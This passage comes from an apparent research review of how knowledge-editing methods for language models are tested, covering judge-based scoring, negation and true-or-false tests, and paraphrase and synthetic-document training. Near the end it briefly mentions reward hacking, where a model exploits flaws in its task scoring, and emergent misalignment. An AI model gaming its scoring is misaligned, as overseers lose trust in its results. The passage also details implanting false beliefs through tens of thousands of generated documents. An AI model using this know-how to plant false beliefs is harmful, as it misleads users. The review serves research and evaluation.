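The extra text takes several forms. One edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, asked about a member of the Indian parliament, correctly began with "Mary Kom" but then added that she was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. A third answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", when the target answer was "April 1st".

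These answers differ in how much they would mislead a user, but the judge is instructed to count repetition as an error even if every repeated name is right. A model that repeats "Röntgen" has a serious fault, but it has learned who won the prize. Yang and colleagues give examples of repetition, irrelevant statements and false statements but don't report how common each is, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from false information.

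*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) judges unedited models more leniently, accepting a clearly stated answer anywhere in the continuation, even in a later sentence. Applied to QAEdit, such a rule would probably count the repeated "Röntgen" as correct. But ignoring everything after the first correct answer would be too lenient. In one of Ye and colleagues' chat examples, the edited model first gives the new fact, then retracts it and answers from its original knowledge. A test that cut the text at the length of the target would count this as a success.

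One plausible reason edited models fail to stop is that the edit target contains only the answer. Training makes "Horacio Coppola" more probable after the question but provides no example of the text ending there. Adding a full stop to each edit target would be an easy way to test this.

The instruction helps the edited model stop. When the model generates until it stops on its own, FT-M scores 20.2% on the bare question and 52.8% with the instruction, perhaps because "Q:" and "A:" suggest a short answer. ROME rises from 47.8% to 55.6%. The instruction also makes the edited answer harder to produce, so the final WILD score combines both effects.

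WILD's own cut-off can cause errors too. If a full stop always ends generation, a model that starts to write "J. K. Rowling" may stop at "J".

### A thousand edits in succession

Yang and colleagues next made 1,000 QAEdit edits to each model, one after another, and tested them only after the last edit. Under WILD, FT-M averaged 40.5% efficacy, WISE 10.9%, GRACE 1.8%, ROME and MEMIT 0.1% each, and MEND 0%. The paper gives 9.3% as the average for all methods except FT-M, but that figure seems to include FT-M. Without it, the average is about 2.8%.

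FT-M's lead is much less attractive given its average specificity of 9.3%, which means it kept some of the edits but changed most unrelated answers. Even a single FT-M edit can change most unrelated answers. On CounterFact with Llama-3-8B, single-edit specificity under WILD was only 13.8%, an exception to the researchers' statement that single edits have minor side effects.

Most of this collapse occurs because later edits damage earlier ones, not because of wording or scoring. ROME's efficacy after 1,000 edits was already between 3.4% and 11.4% under synthetic evaluation, which uses the original question and teacher forcing. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used MEMIT to add five batches of 20 edits to Llama-3-8B and retested every earlier batch after each addition. The first batch scored well initially but declined steeply, and later batches scored lower even when they were first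 added.

No batch size brought either MEMIT or FT-M to 30% on Llama-3-8B. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits at once, and FT-M did best with one edit at a time.

GRACE's result after 1,000 edits needs replication. GRACE stores edits outside the model's weights, so it should forget little. Wang and colleagues reported 93% efficacy after 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-2-7B, but in a very similar test on the chat version of the model, Yang and colleagues' synthetic score for GRACE was 31.7%. The two groups' results for WISE were close, at 77% and 75.6%. A difference in GRACE's settings or software could explain the gap, but neither paper establishes the cause.

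### Responses and later use

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) accepts that teacher forcing inflates scores and notes that editing papers still use it widely. It questions the use of language-model judges because they cost more and can be sensitive to the wording of their instructions. It also argues that a judge evaluates only the output text, so it can't determine whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model.

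Yang and colleagues' figures partly support the objection about cost. When they cut answers at the target's length and kept the instruction, exact string matching gave ROME 78.3%, compared with 78.9% from the judge. The largest difference for any method was 3.3 points. But exact matching doesn't work once the model may write a whole sentence. Searching the sentence for the target isn't an easy substitute, because "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" would pass. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, checked string matching by hand and found that it tends to accept wrong answers.

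*Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about single edits using a different method. It finds that editing a model's weights consistently makes the model more uncertain, and argues that current tests greatly overestimate how reliable such edits are.

Newer methods have begun to use this kind of test. *EtCon* (2025) has a judge read the model's full output, but *EtCon* also prompts the model to reason step by step before answering. This lets the model use the new fact in its reasoning and makes the score hard to compare with one from a short-answer prompt.

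*CrispEdit* (2026) follows WILD for most of its editing tests. It lets the model write up to 40 tokens and uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge, asking each question with and without the instruction. Testing both ways is good practice because QAEdit's results show that the same instruction can make one method fail completely and help another to stop generating.

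## Negated statements and true-or-false questions as tests of an edit

Paraphrase prompts can't show whether an edit has created only a crude link from subject to target, because the edit target is the right answer to all of them. EVOKE's same-subject questions can, because they change the relation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, negated the prompt instead. They edited models to give English as the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, then prompted them with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models still tended to answer "English".

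Liu and colleagues conclude that current editing methods exploit shortcuts and that the methods' reported success is largely an illusion. Edited models do fail these tests, but unedited language models also often mishandle "not", and the paper doesn't measure how often.

### Four combinations of edit and query

The researchers also made edits from negated sentences, which gives four combinations.

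| Sentence used for the edit | Query | Is "English" the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English | … is | yes |
| The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English | … is not | no |
| The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English | … is not | yes |
| The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English | … is | no |

In every row, the score is the share of queries on which the model's output exactly matches the edit target. It should be high in the first and third rows and low in the other two. Liu and colleagues also compute "rectified efficacy", which is the average of the two scores that should be high minus the average of the two that should be low. It is 100 if the edited model always outputs the target when it should and never when it shouldn't, and 0 if "not" has no effect on how often the model outputs the target.

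The experiments used MEMIT and eight related methods to edit Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The related methods were RECT, EMMET, PMET, PRUNE, AdaEdit, AlphaEdit, NAMET and MEMIT with the LTI loss from the EVOKE paper. All nine are locate-then-edit methods that act on the last token of the subject. The edits came from CounterFact, zsRE, MQuAKE (a dataset of multi-hop questions) and Wiki-Counterfact. Each model received 2,000 edits per dataset, in batches of 100.

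The table gives the lowest and highest scores of the nine methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent.

| Dataset | Plain edit, plain query | Plain edit, negated query | Negated edit, negated query | Negated edit, plain query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6–98.4 | 66.9–76.7 | 96.0–97.8 | 75.6–86.4 |
| zsRE | 93.6–96.4 | 83.0–88.6 | 93.6–95.7 | 81.9–91.9 |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7 | 52.4–64.9 | 77.2–95.9 | 67.3–81.8 |
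| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.1–78.3 | 4.2–8.2 | 59.4–73.8 | 34.2–55.8 |

On CounterFact, even with the best method, the edited model gave the edit target after "is not" two times in three. Rectified efficacy ranged from 15.8 to 26.1 on CounterFact and from about 6 to 11 on zsRE. Results for Qwen were similar, although more of its edits also failed on the plain query.

Wiki-Counterfact is an exception to Liu and colleagues' statement that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, because the edited Llama gave the target after "not" in fewer than one case in twelve. This low rate doesn't necessarily show that the model handled the negation correctly. Under the usual weaker rule, the new answer still ranked above the old one on 76% to 81% of these negated queries, and most of the time the model evidently wrote something other than either answer. Liu and colleagues don't explain why this dataset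 differs so much from the others.

### A right answer that shares no words with the edit

In the second test, the model judges a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". The prompt tells it to act as a strict fact-checker and reply with one word, "True" or "False". After the edit, the right answer is "True". An edit that only makes "English" more likely after the name need not make the model more likely to answer "True".

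| Dataset | Llama: efficacy | Llama: answered "True" | Qwen: efficacy | Qwen: answered "True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6–98.4 | 46.1–76.5 | 65.0–93.5 | 27.0–37.3 |
| zsRE | 93.6–96.4 | 60.0–70.9 | 62.8–96.5 | 45.6–55.4 |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7 | 16.3–34.2 | 14.2–72.4 | 11.9–74.1 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.1–78.3 | 45.8–65.8 | 6.4–61.6 | 12.9–18.8 |

Most methods lost a great deal, but not all. On Wiki-Counterfact, AlphaEdit scored 65.4% for efficacy on Llama and 65.8% on the true-or-false test.

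The scoring rule makes these figures hard to read. Liu and colleagues leave out statements on which the unedited model gave neither answer, and statements that the model called true both before and after the edit. They keep those it called true before and false afterwards, which count as failures. Suppose a model answers "True" with probability $p$ each time, at random. Its expected score is then

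$$\frac{(1-p)\,p}{(1-p) + p(1-p)} = \frac{p}{1+p},$$

which is one third when $p$ is one half. So the rule pulls scores down, and 50% isn't the level of guessing.

Under the same rule, a model whose answers never change scores zero. AlphaEdit's 76.5% on CounterFact with Llama therefore reflects a large effect of the edits, one that a simple association between "Darrieux" and the word "English" would be unlikely to produce.

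Editing may have made the model more inclined to answer "True" to any statement. The test can't rule this out, because "True" is the right answer to every statement in it. EMMET's result on MQuAKE with Qwen looks suspicious, because it scored 74.1% on the true-or-false test with an efficacy of only 38.2%, while the other eight methods scored between 11.9% and 16.8% on the test. It's odd that the test has no negative cases, given that the paper is about missing negative cases. Statements that should be false after the edit, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French", would be easy to add.

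The test also changes the format of the prompt. In Yang and colleagues' QAEdit experiments, adding a short instruction was enough to make many edits fail, so some of the drop may come from the format rather than from judging truth. Asking the original question under the same kind of instruction would show how much of the drop the format explains.

An independent experiment found more favourable results for at least one method. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had the model choose between its old answer and the new one. The unedited model chose the new answer 33.7% of the time. After editing with AlphaEdit, it chose the new answer 79.4% of the time, about as often as it gave that answer without being shown options (78.0%). Two editors from outside the locate-then-edit family did much worse. RLEdit fell from 72.5% in free answers to 41.9%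 in the choice test, and UltraEdit fell from 58.5% to 37.3%. However, the options include the new answer, so a crude link from the subject to that answer would help the model choose it. This makes the choice test weaker than the true-or-false test for detecting such a link.

### The argument from the objective

Liu and colleagues trace both failures to what the methods optimise. Leaving aside the part that protects other facts, the methods look for a weight change $\Delta$ that minimises

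$$\lVert (W + \Delta)k - m \rVert,$$

where $k$ is the internal representation at "Darrieux" and $m$ is a state that makes the model continue with "English". The objective concerns the name and the target. The words between them ("is" or "is not") matter only indirectly, and nothing in the objective specifies when the model should *not* say "English".

They compare this with adversarial attacks, in which faint noise added to a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. In both cases, the procedure searches for a small change that produces the wanted output, and nothing in the procedure favors a meaningful change. The analogy is reasonable, but it can't show that an edit works through a meaningless change.

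The negated edits are better evidence that editing does damage. Because words after the name can't affect $k$, only $m$ can record the difference between "is" and "is not". CounterFact's edit targets are false, so "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" is true. Editing Llama with such sentences made it give the false answer to the plain query in 76% to 86% of cases. An unedited model would seldom do that, and the query contains no "not" to confuse it. The damage here is clearly due to editing, which makes these methods unsuitable for teaching a model that something is not the case.

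Even this result probably depends partly on the unedited model, because the search for $m$ uses that model. The search looks for a state that makes the model follow "is not" with "English". If the model handled negation perfectly, a state meaning "her language is English" would make "English" *less* likely after "is not", and the search would have to find a different state. But that state works well if the model tends to repeat an answer despite "not".

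### How unedited models handle "not"

The paper needs a comparison with facts the unedited model already knows, or with new facts given in the prompt, but Liu and colleagues report neither. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) provide something close to both in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, although they did not study editing. They asked eight unedited models the same questions with and without a negation, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", and counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one. The averages ranged from 37% to 71%. Current commercial models also did this often, with 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

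Their Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct is a close relative of the Llama that Liu and colleagues edited. The table puts the two sets of results together.

| Where the fact comes from | Questions | Answer repeated under negation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | RippleEdits | 86.5 |
| Original training | PopQA | 56.7 |
| Text in the prompt | PhantomWiki | 73.2 |
| Text in the prompt | SynthWorlds | 67.8 |
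| Model edit | CounterFact | 66.9–76.7 |
| Model edit | zsRE | 83.0–88.6 |
| Model edit | MQuAKE | 52.4–64.9 |
| Model edit | Wiki-Counterfact | 4.2–8.2 |

The RippleEdits prompts, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", have the same form as the Darrieux query. PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds are about invented people and places, so the model has to take the answer from the accompanying text.

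In this comparison, edited facts don't look unusual. Only zsRE is near the top of the range for unedited facts, and Wiki-Counterfact is far below it. The comparison is rough, because the model versions and questions differ, and Yoon and colleagues used several forms of negation and a language model as judge. They also counted only questions the model had first answered correctly, whereas the edited rates include failed edits. But if Llama repeats known facts after "not" more than half the time, a 70% rate for edited facts is weak evidence that editing caused the problem.

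A fair baseline would also match the facts for confidence, because Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. Edits can make a model very confident. In the zsRE experiment from *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, the log-probability of the new answer after editing with AlphaEdit was on average 14.4 higher than that of the old answer.

If a model gives the same answer to a statement and its negation, that doesn't show that it ignored the "not". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six unedited open models pairs of prompts such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models preferred the right answer on 92% to 97% of the plain prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, about the rate expected from guessing between the two answers. Yet the negation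 moved the odds in the right direction in 95% to 98% of the pairs, so when a model got a negated prompt wrong, it was usually because the odds hadn't moved far enough.

The same could be true of edited facts. If "not" reduced a lead of 14.4 by 8, the odds in favour of the new answer would fall by a factor of about 3,000, but the new answer would still be about 600 times as probable as the old one. This would count as a complete failure on both of Liu and colleagues' scores. Their measurements therefore do not establish their conclusion that "is" and "is not" have little influence. Measuring the change in the odds between the plain and negated queries would have tested it directly.

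The mechanism that Yoon and colleagues describe would explain why negation has little effect on strong edits. In the unedited Gemma 3-12B, "not" makes certain attention heads attend less to the words that determine the answer, such as "Spain". In one of these heads, the share of attention on those words fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it gave the same answer. The content of the words' representations mattered much less. In both learned and edited facts, "not" comes after the subject, so it can change only how much the model attends to the subject. An edit that adds an unusually strong push towards "English" at the name might still determine the answer when the model attends to the name much less, though nobody seems to have tested this.

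### Does precision conflict with meaning?

Liu and colleagues also argue that precise editing and full meaning are conflicting goals, so the whole approach is at fault and better regularisation won't fix it. Their experiments don't establish this, because all nine methods make the same kind of change and the paper doesn't compare them with ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences. Fine-tuning can change more than the subject's representation, so if it failed on negated queries just as often, the more likely cause would be the single sentence, which contains no example of when "English" is wrong.

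The results also show no clear trade-off between an edit's efficacy and how well the edited model handles "not". On CounterFact with Llama, RECT had higher efficacy than EMMET (98.4% against 97.0%) and gave the edit target less often after "not" (69.2% against 76.7%). In the researchers' tables, the target appears after "not" far less often on Wiki-Counterfact than on the other datasets. Yet they say that these errors are usually more common on Wiki-Counterfact and efficacy is lower, which they take as confirmation of the trade-off.

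An objective that omits negated queries doesn't determine how the edited model will answer them, but they can be added. For example, the search for $m$ could include a penalty for "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The LTI loss does something similar by making the edited model process the edit prompt as if the new fact were in its context. With Llama, it reduced MEMIT's failures on negated CounterFact queries only from 69.4% to 66.9%. If Llama often repeats facts that are in its context, as the PhantomWiki result suggests, copying that behaviour can't help much.

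Editing a model that handles negation well would be a more informative experiment. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B to shift its preferences further in response to negation, and the share of answers it changed rose from 58% to 97% on PopQA and from 47% to 85% on their other benchmarks. Its accuracy on the original questions barely changed. If such a model still produced edited facts after "not" but did not produce known facts there, editing would be the cause. Writing more negated facts into the weights is unlikely to be enough to produce such a model. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that trying this with AlphaEdit slightly improved some results but did not solve the basic problem.

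As of October 2026, there appears to be no direct replication of Liu and colleagues' paper or published reply to it. Any replication should use several kinds of negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written with a prefix or with the word "not", so a test that uses only "is not" may partly measure a model's trouble with that wording.

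Their practical worry does get support from tests that don't involve negation. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, and set it tasks where the fact mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. The model mostly failed to apply facts edited in with AlphaEdit. It did apply facts given in the prompt, but often gave them up when challenged. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of varied documents made it much better at both applying the facts and keeping to them, except when they contradicted basic knowledge. However, AlphaEdit worked from single-sentence claims, so the comparison can't separate the effect of changing few weights from that of learning from so little text.

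## Training on many wordings of the same fact

A model could learn many different rules from a single sentence about a capital, so an obvious remedy is to train on more text. The added text can restate the new fact, so that the model learns to give the edit target for other wordings, or it can state other facts, so that the model learns which prompts should not produce the target. Restating the fact usually improves scores on paraphrase prompts, but it can make other kinds of overfitting worse. It also makes the paraphrase scores harder to trust, because the training text resembles the test prompts more closely.

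### Fine-tuning with added sentences

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, set out to show that ordinary fine-tuning can compete with specialised editing methods if one changes the objective and the data. Let $E$ be the set of edits, $P$ a set of added "paraphrases" and $R$ a set of other facts. They minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\,E \cup P \cup R} \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

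where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ its target. Only the target counts towards the loss, whereas their plain fine-tuning baseline also trains the model to predict the words of the prompt.

Each edit sentence comes with 15 paraphrases and 20 other facts, so 10,000 edits give 360,000 training sentences. The paraphrases leave the edit sentence unchanged and only put a few random words from the unedited model before it, as in "The present invention relates. The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". The other facts come from the benchmark's training split, for example "Crate & Barrel was founded in Chicago". The paper's other printed example, "Haines Borough is within Nevada", is false (the borough is in Alaska), so the added facts may include some of the dataset's false edit targets. A false sentence still teaches the model that not every statement ends in "English", but it doesn't preserve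 one of the model's earlier answers.

The table gives results for GPT-J after 10,000 simultaneous edits, in percent. All the fine-tuning rows use LoRA.

| Training data | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalisation | CounterFact specificity | zsRE generalisation | zsRE specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Edits, loss on whole sentence | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 98.9 | 21.4 |
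| Edits, loss on target only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 91.7 | 32.9 |
| … plus random words in front | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 | 98.7 | 29.9 |
| … plus other facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 97.0 | 35.6 |
| MEMIT, for comparison | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

On CounterFact, the copies with random words in front raise generalisation by 30 points and specificity by only 3, while the other facts raise specificity by 34 points and generalisation by 1. Fine-tuning with both additions gets an overall score of 86.5, about the same as MEMIT's 85.8. Training only layers 3 to 5, which are among those that MEMIT changes, raises the score to 91.1.

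### How the added sentences resemble the test

Generalisation rose by 30 points even though the model saw no new wording of the fact. This is probably because some of CounterFact's paraphrase prompts, including those for the Darrieux edit, also begin with irrelevant text, so training with openings such as "The present invention relates" prepares the model for part of the test.

Gangadhar and Stratos also tested 1,266 facts from WikiRecent, a set of recently changed Wikidata entries. GPT-3.5 wrote the test paraphrases, and in the printed examples no irrelevant text precedes them. For instance, "The name of the position held by Nicolaus Bergius is" became "The position held by Nicolaus Bergius is". The full method raised efficacy from 68.1% with plain fine-tuning to 99.6%, and generalisation from 60.4% to 84.6%. The gap between the two scores grew from 7.7 to 15.0 points, whereas on CounterFact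 it shrank from 21.1 to 5.2. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random words, but it suggests that they help much less when the test contains no irrelevant text.

The other facts also resemble the specificity test. Gangadhar and Stratos removed any fact that the evaluation uses, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But CounterFact has only about 34 relations, so the 200,000 added sentences average nearly 6,000 per relation, counting repeats, and the neighbourhood prompts very likely use the same templates. For single edits to GPT-2 XL, the researchers chose the 15 facts most similar to each edit. Specificity was then 69.0%, compared with 40.4% for plain fine-tuning of one layer, while generalisation hardly differed (87.3% against 87.9%). To edit a relation outside the benchmark, someone would first have to collect similar facts about it.

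On zsRE, specificity ended up 8.6 points higher than before editing, perhaps because the model had practised the format of the questions.

The results are much worse for longer generated text. On CounterFact, the full method lowered the fluency score from 622.4 to 352.0 and the consistency score, which measures how well the writing reflects the new fact, from 29.4 to 5.2. Adding a loss on Wikipedia text brought fluency back to 609.2 and consistency to 29.2, with an overall edit score of 84.8. But that consistency score is only about the same as the unedited model's, while MEMIT reached 40.1. By this measure, the new facts had no visible effect on what the fine-tuned model wrote, even though it passed well over 90% of the edit prompts.

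### Rewordings compared with other facts about the subject

The added facts about Crate & Barrel don't stop a model from answering "English" to every question about Danielle Darrieux. Zhang and colleagues tried adding other facts about the edited subject, which could prevent this kind of error. For each edit in EVOKE, their benchmark of overfitting, GPT-4o wrote ten genuine rewordings of the edited fact and ten statements of other facts about the same subject. For an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, a rewording would be "Microsoft was established by Steve Jobs", and another fact would be "Microsoft is headquartered in Redmond".

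MEMIT normally searches for a new subject vector using the edit sentence and five copies of it with random text in front. In one version of the experiment, the researchers replaced those copies with five rewordings with random text. This improved the paraphrase score but worsened the results on every other task. In another version, they added five facts about the same subject to the search, and results on all four overfitting tasks improved.

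Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rewordings teach the model to output the target whenever the subject and relation appear, however the sentence is phrased. With MEMIT, the model could learn an even cruder rule and output the target whenever the subject appears. MEMIT optimises one vector at the word "Microsoft" to work in every training sentence. If those sentences are all rewordings of the same fact, the loss penalises a vector that depends on the exact phrase "is founded by", but a vector that pushes towards "Steve Jobs" regardless of what follows "Microsoft" makes every term small.

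The fact about Redmond adds the term $-\log P(\text{Redmond} \mid \text{Microsoft is headquartered in})$, which the method computes with the same vector in place. If that vector gives "Steve Jobs" a probability of 90% after this prompt, "Redmond" can have at most 10%, and the term is at least 2.3. The search now has to find a vector that lets the words after "Microsoft" affect the answer.

More generally, each kind of added text counts against a different wrong rule.

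| Added text | Example for the Mauritius edit | Wrong rule that it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Random words before the edit sentence | The present invention relates. The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis | "Port Louis" only when the sentence opens the text |
| Rewording | The government of Mauritius sits in Port Louis | "Port Louis" only after the exact edit prompt |
| Another fact about the subject | The currency of Mauritius is the rupee | "Port Louis" after any mention of Mauritius |
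| The same relation for another subject | The capital of Madagascar is Antananarivo | "Port Louis" after any mention of a capital |

The improvement on EVOKE's same-subject questions is the least surprising, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately wrote the added facts in the form of those test prompts. The gains on multi-hop questions and on questions about other subjects are better evidence, since those prompts differ more from the training text. Even so, ROME did better on all four overfitting tasks with the researchers' own remedy, Learn the Inference, than with added data. Learn the Inference also needs no extra sentences.

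### Tens of thousands of documents about one fact

Synthetic document finetuning varies the training text much more. Slocum and colleagues start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false fact is true. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then specific documents of each type, and then writes and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens on a single fact, for about $80. The researchers mix in 40,000 ordinary web documents and fine-tune with LoRA.

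They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time. For the claim about baking cakes at 450°F, the tests of indirect use included:

- a practical task, such as making a web page with a baking recipe;
- a question about a consequence, such as safety rules for commercial bakery kitchens;
- a rough estimate, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens.

To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the false fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact in a four-turn conversation. A language model judged which version of the fact each answer supported.

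Document training did well on both sets of tests for most facts, and the warning about false training lowered its scores only slightly. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning didn't consistently weaken the implanted facts, and the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Although all the documents were in English, questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean gave similar results to English ones, which is strong evidence that the model had learned more than particular wordings.

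The experiment most relevant to overfitting held the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, the documents were paraphrases of the original description. Greater variety made little difference to how well the model answered direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved performance when the model had to use the fact in a task or an estimate. So paraphrases are enough to teach a model to state even a complicated fact, but not to apply it as well as more varied documents do.

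AlphaEdit, the locate-then-edit method that did poorly in the same tests, did not improve consistently when Slocum and colleagues gave it more rewrites of each claim. More wordings alone are apparently not enough to make the method work well, though each rewrite was still one short sentence.

The number of documents also matters. Models usually began to accept the false facts after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. If the number of training steps stayed the same, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using a large set for the more plausible facts, but not for facts that plainly contradict common knowledge. For one of these, agreement with the false fact fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000.

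### Where document training fails

Facts of this last kind caused most of the failures. After training on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A test with only one of these tasks would have overstated or understated how far the model had adopted the belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same concern about the technique in general, since a model may express a taught belief in some contexts but not others, or may only be playing a role.

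The judge also skipped ambiguous answers, so the scores are shares of only the answers that clearly supported one version. A model that often avoided the subject could still score well.

Training on documents can also cause a broader kind of overfitting, in which the model brings up the implanted fact when asked about related topics. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to say that the ALS drug Relyvrio had excellent trial results. Asked how the US drug regulator evaluates treatments for rare neurological diseases, a model trained this way may offer Relyvrio as an example. All 40,000 training documents are about the implanted fact, so they include no examples of text that doesn't mention it. Mixing in web pages reduced the problem. Putting a fixed tag before each document, and leaving the tag out of the loss, reduced it further, because the model could then learn to bring up the fact mainly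 after the tag. The trained model still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

Models can also learn claims from documents that explicitly deny them. When the researchers put a notice at the top of every training document stating that its contents were false, only the least plausible facts were learned less well. Similarly, edited models often give the edit target after "is not".

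Slocum and colleagues may also have overfitted their procedure to Llama 3 70B, the model they refined it on. Llama got the highest scores, while Gemma and Qwen 3 without reasoning scored about 20% lower on two of the tests. The researchers can't tell whether Llama is easier to teach or whether their choices happen to suit it. The second possibility can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4.1 also did very well when they trained it on synthetic conversations.

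Later work also finds that results depend on the test. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models trained on 10,000 documents about one fact held to it better under pushback than a model trained to adopt whatever facts its prompt listed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts Slocum and colleagues' tests to beliefs about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. It also tests whether the model rates examples of its own reward hacking more favourably. It concludes that document training did not prevent emergent misalignment, the broader bad behaviour that learning to reward hack can cause. So an implanted belief may affect a model's answers without changing how the model responds to later training.

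### When the test paraphrases resemble the training paraphrases

Once a developer trains on paraphrases, new paraphrases from the same source are no longer a test of new wording. Suppose a language model writes paraphrases from 20 sentence templates, all equally common, and the developer trains on 15 paraphrases of each of 100 facts. A further paraphrase of one of those facts then has a

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 54\%$$

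chance of being an exact copy of a training sentence. Removing the copies is easy, but the remaining 46% use templates that the model has almost certainly practised on other facts, because the training set has 1,500 sentences and only 20 templates.

A model trained on generated text can learn the generator's style along with the facts. This may have happened in De Cao and colleagues' zsRE experiments, where training on back-translations helped their editor less with human-written questions than with new back-translations. Slocum and colleagues' documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and asking a model trained on them whether it had any surprising beliefs often led it to reveal the implanted fact. A test question from the same generator might contain a similar cue without anyone noticing.

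One can separate training text from test text in at least four ways. The examples assume an edit about Mauritius.

| Split | Training text | Test prompt | What training and test may still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| By wording | GPT-4o writes "The capital city of Mauritius is Port Louis" | GPT-4o writes "The capital city of the island of Mauritius is" | template and style |
| By template | No fact in the training set uses "the seat of government of" | The seat of government of Mauritius is in | the generator's style |
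| By generator | GPT-4o writes all the paraphrases | A person types "whats the capital of mauritius again" | the task of naming the capital |
| By task | Every text states what the capital is | Write an address label for a ministry in Mauritius | only the fact |

Testing on fresh edits, as in a held-out pair, doesn't replace any of these splits if the same generator writes the paraphrases for both sets. Changing the generator doesn't guarantee new templates either, since two language models may both write "The capital city of Mauritius is". The developer should therefore compare the two sets and remove templates that occur in both. A test template should also be missing from the training text for every fact, not just the one being tested, as in Levy and colleagues' test of unseen question templates.

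A split by task is the strictest of the four, but its results are the hardest to interpret. A model might fail to address the label because it has overfitted to statements about capitals, or because it is bad at writing addresses. Giving the unedited model the same task for a capital it already knows, such as Antananarivo, would help show which. The extra work is worthwhile because Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on paraphrases and models trained on varied documents performed almost the same on direct questions, but very differently on tasks that required using the fact.
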